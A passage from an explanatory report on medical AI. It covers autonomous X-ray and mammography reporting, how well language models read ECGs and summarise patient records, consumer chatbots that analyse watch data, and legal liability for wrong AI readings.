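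The review's average of 42.3% of X-rays cleared is also doubtful. For the Danish study it uses 28%, which is the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared. For a Dutch study it lists 53%, but *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports a 15% reduction in reporting work.

Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. It first runs the software on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The software then writes preliminary reports, which hospital and company staff monitor, before it starts issuing final ones. A dashboard continues to show what the software has reported, but not what it has missed. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence was more cautious than the reviewers. In 2023 it found too little UK evidence to support AI for chest X-rays outside research, according to *Artificial Intelligence in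 UK Hospital Medicine* (Carroll, Boodhoo and colleagues, 2025).

### Mammograms that no radiologist opens

In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist reads all the remaining examinations. An outside body assessed the product, but Vara has not named that body, according to The Next Web. Vara's announcement does not include a threshold, the share of scans the software is expected to report alone, or a miss rate.

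The best available indication comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from Vara, where Bunk is chief technology officer. The software tagged some examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear one it had classified as highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment for differences between the two groups of examinations, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers when they used the software.

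In PRAIM, radiologists read every examination, so the study tested AI support, not autonomous reporting. The software tagged 262,055 examinations, or 56.7%, as normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women and found cancer in 45. That is about one cancer per 5,800 examinations tagged normal, and 1.6% of all the cancers found. Without a human reader, those 45 women would have received a normal result.

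Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The higher detection comes from helping radiologists with the examinations they do read, so a programme could have this benefit without removing the reader from any examinations. Removing the reader reduces work and false alarms, but slightly more cancers are missed.

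The count of 45 also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a sample with extra cancer cases, using software that scored examinations from 1 to 10. Among the examinations with the lowest score, radiologists had found three cancers at screening, and another 23 appeared before the next round. A programme that relied on the software alone would have missed all 26. Only three of those misses would have resulted from removing the radiologists, because they had also cleared the mammograms in the other 23 cases. Some of those 23 cancers may not have been visible yet.

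*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) was closer to a test of autonomous reporting. Mammograms from 31,301 women in Spain went through standard double reading and, in parallel, a procedure in which AI excluded low-risk examinations and supported radiologists with the rest. The examinations left for radiologists were about a third of the total, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

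The AI procedure reduced radiologists' work by nearly 64% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose by about 15%, exceeding the trial's limit. The increase came from ordinary digital mammograms, while recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the breast in layers. Double reading protected the women in the trial from the AI's exclusions. However, the overall detection rate combines any cancers missed among the excluded examinations with the additional cancers found among the rest, so it cannot show how many cancers would have been missed because of the exclusions alone.

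### Whether to remove the last reader

The main argument for autonomous reporting is that there are too few radiologists, while screening programmes are extending to more age groups. But sorting scans by risk already saves much of the work. MASAI cut readings by 44% with a radiologist still reading every scan, and the Spanish trial cut them by about 20 percentage points more by leaving some scans without a human reader. The two programmes differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the gain from removing the last reader. That gain may matter a lot where people would otherwise face a long wait or no screening at all.

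Speed matters more for some scans than others. At the polyclinic in Kaunas, a person whose X-ray is clear gets the result immediately instead of waiting for a radiologist's report. A woman with a normal mammogram would also prefer to hear sooner, but the delay doesn't usually affect her treatment. Autonomous reporting could shorten waits for patients with disease if radiologists used the time saved to read suspicious scans earlier.

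Reading examinations that AI has tagged normal also finds very few cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 among 262,055 such examinations. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each, so two readers would need about 5,700 hours in total to read them all, or roughly 126 hours per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 68 women for each of those cancers, compared with about seven per cancer in the study as a whole. The reading may have mattered a great deal for the 45 women. A programme could still reasonably decide that the same hours would prevent more harm elsewhere, but only if it actually used them there.

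The human check may also be less effective than it appears. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. In the group that used the software, they found one cancer in about 7,700 examinations tagged normal, compared with one in about 4,300 in the control group, where they couldn't see the tag. Seeing the word "normal" may have made them look less carefully, as the experiments on automation bias would predict. But the numbers are small, and part of the difference could have come from radiologists choosing when to use the software. If the tag did cause the difference, hiding the tag is a possible alternative to removing the reader.

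A radiologist can notice things that the software was not built to find. A mammogram may show lymph nodes enlarged by lymphoma, and an X-ray taken for a cough may show a shoulder problem. Software that checks for a fixed list of findings can clear such a scan with high confidence. Vara is limited to women without symptoms, which reduces this risk because incidental disease is rarer among them. ChestLink checks for many findings, but it can report on any adult, including people whose symptoms might have led a radiologist to recommend a CT scan despite a normal X-ray.

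Performance can also change after approval, when a clinic buys a new machine, the population changes or the maker updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same mammography AI. The older version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but the difference shows that the same cut-off score can put different cancers in the unread group after an update, so a service would need to retest its threshold each time.

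Vara monitors for drift with a system called ATMON. It tracks mammography hardware, the software's daily output, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. This should catch a fault that suddenly changes how many scans the software clears, but it is much less likely to catch a modest rise in missed cancers. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 40,000 women over 20 months and would expect to find about 250 cancers, and chance alone commonly moves that number by about 16. If radiologists had not read the examinations tagged normal, the site would have missed about four of those cancers. Even if the AI's misses tripled, the site would miss only about eight more.

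Cancer registries can reveal missed cancers when women return with symptoms, but this can take two years or more. Having radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans is faster. But at the miss rate in PRAIM, a sample of 3,000 would more likely than not contain no cancer that a radiologist could find, so programmes would have to pool their audits. They could also start by having radiologists read every cleared scan without acting on the AI's report, as Oxipit does in its supervised stage, and compare the results before removing the human reader.

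### What the approved uses have in common

IDx-DR, ChestLink and Vara's software each handle one kind of image, and their reports stand alone only when they clear the patient. A specialist or radiologist decides whether patients with positive results have a disease that requires treatment, and also deals with images that the software cannot judge. This limits the harm from false alarms, but no human reader checks the cleared scans for disease that the software missed.

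The approvals rely on different protections against false reassurance. IDx-DR and Vara's software are used in screening, where most people have no symptoms and a repeat test is due in a year or two. ChestLink and Vara's software clear only the scans they classify with the most confidence, while IDx-DR gives a result for almost everyone. Oxipit and Vara also promise monitoring, and Vara adds an automatic return to human reading.

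Patients who have a chest X-ray in hospital usually have no repeat scheduled, and many of them are ill. The same software can therefore be a reasonable choice for drivers' health certificates in Kaunas but a poor one for a hospital ward, unless the hospital has measured the software's misses on its own patients and still has radiologists read a sample of the X-rays the software clears.

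## Language models that read or summarise patient data

ChestLink and Vara's software each read one kind of image and choose from a few fixed answers, so a hospital can count how often they are wrong. A general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, accepts almost any data and answers in prose. It can merge a patient's old laboratory reports, describe an ECG and comment on ten years of readings from a watch. It does some of these tasks well and others hardly better than guessing. The form of the data seems to explain much of the difference.

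### How the data reach the model

The simplest way to give a language model patient data is to paste the values in as text. A line such as "potassium 5.9 mmol/L, reference range 3.5 to 5.1" gives the model exactly what the laboratory reported. This works for a page of blood results, but a glucose monitor that measures every five minutes produces about 105,000 readings a year, and a watch can produce millions.

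Software may therefore condense a long series into averages before the model receives it. Suppose a glucose monitor records these 12 values during one hour of the night, in mg/dL:

118, 112, 104, 95, 82, 61, 48, 52, 74, 98, 113, 123

In this example, one hour of overnight glucose readings averages 90, which is unremarkable. But three readings in a row are below 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, and one is 48, low enough to be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. If the other seven hours averaged 110, the average for the whole night would be 107.5, and no model could detect the low from that number alone.

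The software could also pass on the lowest value and the number of minutes below 70, which would reveal this episode. But someone has to choose these statistics in advance, and the ones that suit glucose may not suit a heart rhythm. Six intervals between heartbeats of 0.6, 1.1, 0.7, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds average 0.8 seconds, or 75 beats a minute. A regular heartbeat can have the same average, so the average hides the irregularity that suggests atrial fibrillation.

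Developers usually give a general model an ECG as a picture. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki, 2026) drew ten-second recordings, sampled 500 times a second, as images at most 1,280 pixels wide, with the 12 leads in two columns. If each column shows the full ten seconds, each second of signal gets at most 64 pixels across. An ST segment raised by one millimetre on the ECG grid then moves the line by only two or three pixels.

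A separate sensor model can also process the signal first. OpenTSLM, a research system, takes in the ECG as a series of numbers instead of a picture. In other designs, a dedicated ECG program reads the waveform and passes its findings to a language model, which explains them. The language model can't check those findings against the waveform, so it will probably explain a wrong finding as fluently as a correct one.

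### Reading ECGs

Several tests in 2026 gave ECGs to general models without training them for the task. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) asked yes-or-no questions about 17 diagnoses on more than 6,400 recordings. Ahammad and colleagues asked whether each of 1,488 ECGs was normal or abnormal. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked for a short written interpretation. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 2,569 important abnormalities each model found.

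| Test | General models | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, March | GPT-5.2, the best of those tested | 64–68% of diagnoses right; guessing gives about 50% | Two physicians, on a sample of the cases: 81–86% |
| Ahammad and colleagues, June | GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scored an abnormal ECG above a normal one 51–53% of the time; guessing gives 50% | Networks built for the task: 92–94% |
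| Li and colleagues, July | Seven, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 | Average score 17 out of 100 | The same models merging written reports: 86 |
| Gao and colleagues, August | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found 9.6%, 7.6% and 5.1% of the abnormalities | The researchers' own ECG model: 50.8% |

Detail lost in drawing the images cannot alone explain the low scores in the test by Ahammad and colleagues, because the purpose-built networks used the same kind of image. On ECGs with a grid, GPT-5.2 labelled 83% of the abnormal recordings correctly, but the published figures imply that it also labelled about 83% of the normal ones as abnormal.

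Oh and colleagues led the models through each diagnosis step by step to find where they failed. On the sample that the physicians also read, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right textbook criterion at least 96% of the time. It correctly judged whether the ECG met that criterion only about 60% of the time, and it chose the correct range for a measurement 36% of the time in one collection and 55% in the other. The physicians, a general practitioner and a specialist in internal medicine, were right at least 87% of the time on both of these steps. When the researchers supplied the correct findings in words, Gemini 3 Flash reached the right diagnosis more than 90% of the time, so it failed at reading the image rather than at applying medical knowledge.

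The researchers also swapped in an ECG from a different patient. Gemini's diagnoses fell to about the level of guessing, so it had been using some information from the right image. Yet it still got almost 90% as far through the steps as before, partly because the first step needs only textbook knowledge. Doctors should therefore not treat a sensible explanation beneath an AI diagnosis as evidence that the finding is on the tracing.

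OpenTSLM, which received the signal as numbers, got only 52–54% of the diagnoses right. It is a small model, so this doesn't rule out the approach, but using numbers instead of images is not enough by itself. Models trained on ECGs did better. One of them, ECG-R1, got 80–86% right, though it had trained on data from the same two collections.

The results from Gao and colleagues need more caution. They built the winning model and trained it to write structured reports, so a general model that words its findings differently could be at a disadvantage. Their list of "urgent" findings also includes an old heart attack, which is seldom an emergency. Their model still missed almost half of the abnormalities.

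They did, however, separate invented findings from omitted ones. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models mostly invented findings, and 63–72% of their claims had no support. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly left findings out, omitting 64% of them. Omissions are harder for a cardiologist to catch than inventions, as with missed episodes on a Holter recording.

*Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* tested whether models give the same answer when they reread an ECG. Five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, each read 13 ECGs five times and got 52–65% of the classifications right. They did worst on the ST segment and T wave, which can show a heart attack, getting 20–42% right. The most consistent models were not necessarily the most accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the models.

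OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. Ahammad and colleagues also caution that their result does not apply to language models with ECG training or access to specialised tools. For now, a general chatbot's reading of an ECG image is much weaker evidence than the output of dedicated ECG software.

### Summaries of records and visits

Language models are much better with data that someone has already put into words, but their summaries can still contain different kinds of error. Suppose a record shows that a patient stopped taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, after a stomach bleed. If the summary adds a stroke, the model has invented a finding. If it mentions the stopped drug but not the bleed, it omits the reason for stopping, and the next doctor may prescribe the drug again. A summary stating that the patient takes warfarin changes the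 meaning of the record. A single accuracy score combines these errors, although some are easier for a reader to notice than others.

CardioBench gives a rough idea of how often models omit things. Its 2,263 tasks came from patient records and examination data at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. In one kind of task, the model had to merge laboratory, imaging and other reports from different dates into a chronological account. Sixteen cardiology physicians wrote the reference answers and listed the points each answer had to contain, and two senior cardiologists checked them.

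The published score combines the share of required points in the answer with a rating of its overall quality, apparently from another language model. The seven models averaged 86 for merging reports and 75 for writing admission records. For merging, the quality rating was about 17 points higher than the share of required points. The figures for another task imply that the two measures count equally. If they do here too, the merged reports averaged about 95 for quality but contained only about 78% of the required points. For admission records, the share was about 63%.

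Even in the task that suited the models best, accounts that seemed nearly perfect omitted roughly one required point in five. The gap between quality and coverage was widest in tasks that required more judgment. Plans for treating a heart emergency scored 87 for quality but covered 35% of the required points. Some of the missing points may be minor, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on how finely the physicians divided the answers and how well the scoring recognises synonyms.

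The benchmark does not count invented facts or changed meanings separately. An invented stroke could lower the quality rating, but it would not affect the share of required points. The scoring also compares the model's answer with the physicians' reference answer, not with the whole record, so it could miss an important omission that the physicians also made. If the original radiology report was wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the error and score well.

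Another reason for caution is that the models averaged 17% on five-option multiple-choice questions about medical ethics, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues suggest a faulty answer key as one possible explanation. This doesn't invalidate the results for summaries, but an independent team should check a sample of the items.

Li and colleagues recommend that drafts link each statement to its source, that software check for unsupported additions and missing critical values, and that a clinician verify the result. The links could make the clinician's check much quicker, but they mainly help catch statements that are invented or change the source's meaning, because an omitted finding has no sentence to link. A doctor who checks only the text may miss either kind of error, as happened in the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages.

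### Chatbots connected to watches and medical records

Consumer products now give chatbots access to this kind of data without a clinician in between. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Users could connect Apple Health, MyFitnessPal, Peloton and several other services, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026). Anthropic launched a similar product for Claude a few days later. OpenAI first gave access through a waiting list. On 23 July it began offering the feature to adults in the United States on the web and on Apple devices, with connections to Apple Health and supported medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). An Android version followed in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026).

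Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, tested both companies' products in January with ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). ChatGPT gave his heart health an F, which rose to a D when he also connected his medical records. Claude gave him a C. Fowler's doctor disagreed with ChatGPT and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

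ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate jumped whenever he got a new watch. A doctor who saw the graph and knew when he had changed watches might well have suspected the device, but ChatGPT treated the readings as information about his heart. Fowler's own doctor ordered a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which neither chatbot had suggested.

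Fowler then asked the same question repeatedly. ChatGPT gave grades ranging from F to B, and Claude gave grades from C to B−. In some conversations, ChatGPT didn't use his age, sex or recent blood tests, although it had access to them.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently each time. It said it was working on more stable answers. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots and that Claude can provide only general context for health data. Both companies say their products do not diagnose or replace doctors, which also matters for whether the FDA treats the products as medical devices.

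MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts Fowler's column with a federal health official's account, and notes that ChatGPT's response included the caveat that its grade was based on watch data alone. This is a fair defence of the first F, but it does not explain the D ChatGPT gave once it had his records, or the later swings in the grade.

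The test can't show how often the products are wrong, because it involved one healthy man and no medical standard exists for a letter grade of heart health. The inconsistency is more informative, because the same data cannot justify both an F and a B, whatever the correct grade is. Fowler used the January version, and OpenAI says the July release builds on feedback from early testers. But user feedback is a poor way to find this kind of error, because most users have no cardiologist to tell them that a grade is wrong.

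Fowler did find the chatbot useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Software can answer such questions by calculating from stored values, and the user can check the answer against the graph in the watch's app. Grading heart health also requires judging which measurements to trust.

### AI-drafted radiology reports

In radiology, a language model can draft a report that a specialist then signs. Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and produces preliminary report text. In June, the company announced that the FDA had designated First Read a breakthrough device (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 2 has also received the designation. It compares the current images with earlier scans and the patient's history before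 it drafts a report (Yesil, *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, 2026).

The FDA gives this designation to devices that could reasonably be expected to improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The company gets more frequent advice from the agency and priority when it applies for authorisation. Designation is not clearance or approval, and doesn't allow the company to sell the device. The device must still meet the usual legal standard for safety and effectiveness, and the FDA can refuse to authorise it.

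Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, reports that Harrison.Rad 2 reduced reporting time by 49% in preliminary studies and identified 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed on their own. The second figure is easy to misread because it covers only the abnormalities radiologists missed. If they miss 10 of 100, the software would identify about six of those ten. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other 90 the software would miss, how many false findings it would report, or whether radiologists who work from its drafts would overlook more themselves.

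The time saved by AI-drafted reports does patients no harm if it comes from typing less, but it might if it comes from looking at the scan for less time, as may have happened with the mammograms tagged normal in the German study. Trials of these reports should therefore measure how long radiologists look at the images as well as how long they take to finish the report.

Harrison.Rad 2 is still investigational, and Yesil writes that radiologists must keep full control of the final sign-off. For that control to be meaningful, the radiologist has to compare the draft, including its negative statements, with the images. A sentence such as "no collapsed lung" is easy to accept because it appears in so many normal reports. The radiologist also has to search the scan for anything the draft leaves out, and check details such as left and right, the dates of earlier scans and whether a lump has grown.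 Forming an opinion before reading the draft may help, although the experiments on reading order had mixed results.

### When no clinician is involved

A person who asks a chatbot about watch data at home has no expert to correct the answer. The chatbot can still help explain terms, plot a trend or prepare questions for an appointment. The user can check most of this against the original report or the graph in the watch's app. Asking which dates and measurements the answer is based on also helps, although the chatbot may get this wrong too.

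A user can quickly test a chatbot's consistency by repeating the question in a new conversation. If the answers differ as much as Fowler's grades did, the user should disregard them all. Even consistent answers may be wrong. For an irregular heartbeat, the watch's own notification feature is a better guide than a chatbot's opinion of a picture of the tracing, because the watch's maker has measured how accurately the feature detects one.

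How to respond depends mainly on the person's symptoms and on what they would do because of the answer.

| Situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Chest pain, fainting, severe breathlessness, or sudden weakness or trouble speaking | Call for emergency help, whatever the chatbot or watch reports |
| A low-glucose alert in someone who takes insulin | Follow the treatment plan for low blood sugar at once, then tell the clinician if it keeps happening |
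| An irregular-rhythm notification without symptoms | Arrange for a clinician to review a recording |
| A laboratory result outside its reference range, or a new diagnosis from the chatbot | Ask the clinician who ordered the test, or a family doctor, before accepting the explanation |
| Advice to start, stop or change a medicine | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before acting |
| A gradual change in a watch measurement, without symptoms | Check whether the device or its software changed, then mention it at the next appointment |
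| A good grade, or "nothing abnormal" | Keep planned tests and appointments, and see a doctor about any symptoms that continue |

An alarming answer may worry a healthy person and lead to a doctor's appointment, but a reassuring one can do more harm if it persuades someone who is ill to put off seeing a doctor. Topol warned about both effects when he saw Fowler's results. The chatbot may also have received only averages, so a reassuring answer could miss an episode like the night-time low.

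Someone who sees a doctor should bring the original laboratory report or stored recording, not just the chatbot's summary, which may leave out the important part.

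## Who is liable when a reading is wrong

A patient harmed by a wrong reading can seek compensation from the clinician who signed it, the hospital, or the company that made the software. Claims against clinicians and hospitals usually allege negligence, or careless conduct. A claim against the company can also rest on product liability, which covers harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. A clinician who reviewed a reading as regulations require can still face a negligence claim, though a court may take that review into account.

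### What the patient has to prove

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes these elements as common to the United States and Germany. Suppose a radiologist misses a small bleed on a brain scan, and another doctor then gives the patient a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse. The radiologist owed the patient a duty because they had taken on the reading of the scan. They breached it only if a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The patient must also show that a correct reading would have led to a better outcome, for example because the doctor would have withheld the drug.

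Jurors can find it hard to accept that a missed abnormality may be an innocent mistake. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it and wonder how a trained reader overlooked it. This hindsight bias matters a good deal in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that in an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

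Product liability is similarly complicated, because software that misses a tumour is not necessarily defective. If the maker says it finds 90% of tumours, a missed one may be among the 10% it was expected to miss. The patient has a stronger claim if a fault stopped the software from working as designed, or if the maker did not warn of a known limit. The disabled analysis step in the Philips heart monitors and the transmission limit of iRhythm's patch could support such claims, though each patient would still have to prove that the problem caused their injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that causation is especially hard to prove when nobody can explain how a model reached its answer.

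### The United States, England and the European Union

| | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a doctor was negligent | Often a jury, after hearing experts hired by each side | A judge | Varies by country; in Germany a judge, who relies heavily on a court-appointed expert |
| Whether product liability covers standalone software | Varies between states and courts | Generally not | Yes, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

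American courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product, but some have become more willing. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Makers of medical devices also have a defence that other companies lack. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices approved through the FDA's strictest process. Most AI readers reached the market by less demanding routes, where this defence is much weaker.

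In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and judges, publishes non-binding statements on new technology. In a consultation draft in early 2026, it took the view that the act would apply to AI built into a physical product, but essentially not to AI sold on its own. On that view, a patient might have a product claim over an ECG machine with a faulty built-in program, but not over the same program running on a hospital's computer. The taskforce planned to release its final statement in July, and the Law Commission intends to review product liability.

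A patient can still sue an English software company for negligence, and Phillips sees an advantage in the flexibility of negligence law. A court can examine what the manufacturer claimed, how the hospital tested the tool and what the doctor did with it, and can hold more than one of them liable. The disadvantage is that the outcome is unpredictable, because there is no body of English case law applying negligence to medical AI. She expects guidance from professional bodies to influence what courts require of a reasonable doctor.

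The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that it covers software. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies which put AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive. The injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update after the sale.

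The directive leaves the question of whether a doctor was careless to national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, a 2025 World Health Organization survey found that only four countries in its European region had liability standards for errors by medical AI.

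### When a clinician signs a wrong reading

A doctor who signs an AI reading adopts it, so a court would probably judge it much like a reading the doctor had made alone. If the software labels an ECG as atrial fibrillation and a competent doctor would have recognised extra heartbeats instead, the label is a weak excuse. It is weaker still where professional standards call for a doctor to check the software's reading, as those of the American cardiology societies do for the standard ECG.

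English courts have held people who clear screening tests to a strict standard. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because screeners had reported cervical smears as negative when the slides contained abnormalities they could not safely have dismissed. The case did not involve AI, but a reader who signs a program's "normal" result on a similar slide would be in much the same position.

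A claim requires injury as well as carelessness. Some doctors may have been careless with the tracings of the Swedish patients who wrongly started anticoagulants, but a patient who took the drug for a few weeks without ill effect would have little injury to claim for. A patient who had a stroke caused by bleeding could have a large claim over the same kind of mistake.

The hospital may share the liability. It is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and Phillips argues that whoever buys the software has some obligation to assess it and keep monitoring it. If a hospital knew that the software often mislabelled pacemaker rhythms and told nobody, a patient could blame the hospital even if a doctor's failure to notice the error was understandable.

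Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) argue in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* that developers often add a clinician to make the final decision, and that this person can end up bearing the legal liability. The clinician can recheck everything, which uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save, or rely on the system and accept responsibility for errors they had little chance of catching. One design they prefer is to let the AI alone handle the cases it can safely decide and leave the rest to clinicians. That would make responsibility clearer, but nobody would check the AI's cases individually.

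### When a clinician overrides a correct reading

If the AI was right and the doctor rejected its answer, a court still has to decide whether a reasonable doctor could have read the scan the same way. However, the AI's finding gives the patient's lawyer evidence that the abnormality was detectable and that the doctor had a warning. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. The lawyer could then show jurors, for example, the AI's mark around a bleed that the radiologist dismissed.

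The value of this evidence depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Most of the AI's alarms for ventricular tachycardia in the study by Johnson and colleagues were false, so a cardiologist who rejects one after looking at the strip will usually be right. Patients have no reason to sue when the cardiologist was right, so a jury sees only the cases in which the rejection was wrong. A short note of the reason for rejecting the alarm, such as "movement artefact, normal beats visible in the second channel", would help show that the cardiologist examined the data.

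A doctor who follows the AI can also be negligent. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an older analysis of eight scenarios in American law, which concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. Under that analysis, a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation could be liable if it is wrong, but not if it is correct and the patient does well. This seemed to give doctors a reason to ignore AI whenever it departed from normal practice, but experiments with potential jurors have since found a different pattern.

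### When a clinician signs a summary without opening the source

Whether a clinician had a duty to check the original data depends largely on their job. A radiologist who takes on a scan has to look at it. A family doctor has no duty to repeat a specialist's work and can ordinarily rely on the radiologist's written report. An AI summary may not deserve the same reliance, particularly if no specialist checked it. Courts have little case law on how far a reasonable doctor may trust one.

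In the earlier example, a summary omits the stomach bleed that led a patient to stop taking warfarin. A doctor who prescribes the drug again might argue that the summary gave no sign of a problem. The patient's lawyer would reply that the summary showed the patient had stopped warfarin, that doctors rarely stop it without a reason, and that a careful doctor would have looked for the reason. The argument for looking is stronger when the possible harm is greater and when the source is easier to open. It is also strong when the summary conflicts with what the patient says.

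A court would have more reason to blame the developer, or the hospital that connected the software to the wrong records, if the doctor could not have checked the software's inputs. The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. But if the doctor knew that the inputs were often incomplete, signing without further inquiry could itself be careless.

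Even if an AI-written message complies with a disclosure law such as California's AB 3030, a patient harmed by a mistake in it could still argue that a reasonable doctor would have opened the test result before sending the message.

### When nobody opens home-monitoring data

A duty to check data usually begins when a clinician or service takes responsibility for it. Under a long-established principle of American law, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the other person relied on the help. A clinic that gives a patient a glucose monitor and says "our nurses will watch your readings" has made such an undertaking, and the patient may ignore a worrying number because they expect a nurse to call.

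In England, the Supreme Court reached a related result in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018). A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information that could foreseeably injure them. A monitoring service that wrongly suggests someone is reading its data could face the same argument.

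Applied to monitoring data, these general principles probably lead to the following results.

| Situation | Probable duty to look |
|---|---|
| A doctor orders a two-week heart patch after a patient faints | Yes, when the recording is ready, and sooner if an alert arrives |
| A clinic says that staff check home readings every weekday | Yes, on the days it promised |
| A clinic clearly says that nobody looks between appointments | At the appointment, or earlier if someone learns of a problem |
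| A patient uploads months of watch data that nobody asked for | Not to search all of it, but a message about symptoms needs a response |

A disclaimer will not always protect the clinic. If a high-risk patient is monitored to catch a dangerous rhythm quickly, a clinic that collects the data but tells the patient that nobody will look at it has arguably chosen a careless way to monitor. The patient would still have to prove that someone who looked would have acted in time. Thirty-two minutes of ventricular tachycardia might leave time for a call, but a rhythm that kills within two minutes probably would not.

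The hardest question is whether a clinic can meet its duty by letting software monitor the data and reviewing only the readings it flags. Nobody can read 288 glucose values a day for every patient, so a court would be unlikely to demand it. The court might ask whether the clinic had chosen suitable software, tested it, arranged for someone to respond to alerts and checked that the data were arriving. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts say there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability, even in radiology.

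Payment rules may also affect what a patient can reasonably expect. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposal for codes that would let hospitals bill for algorithmic readings, including those of heart-rhythm recordings, without a physician's analysis. If the proposal succeeds, a patient billed for the interpretation of a recording will no longer be able to infer that a physician interpreted it. A hospital that uses such a code would have good reason to tell the patient that no physician did the analysis.

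### Mock juries and a missed brain bleed

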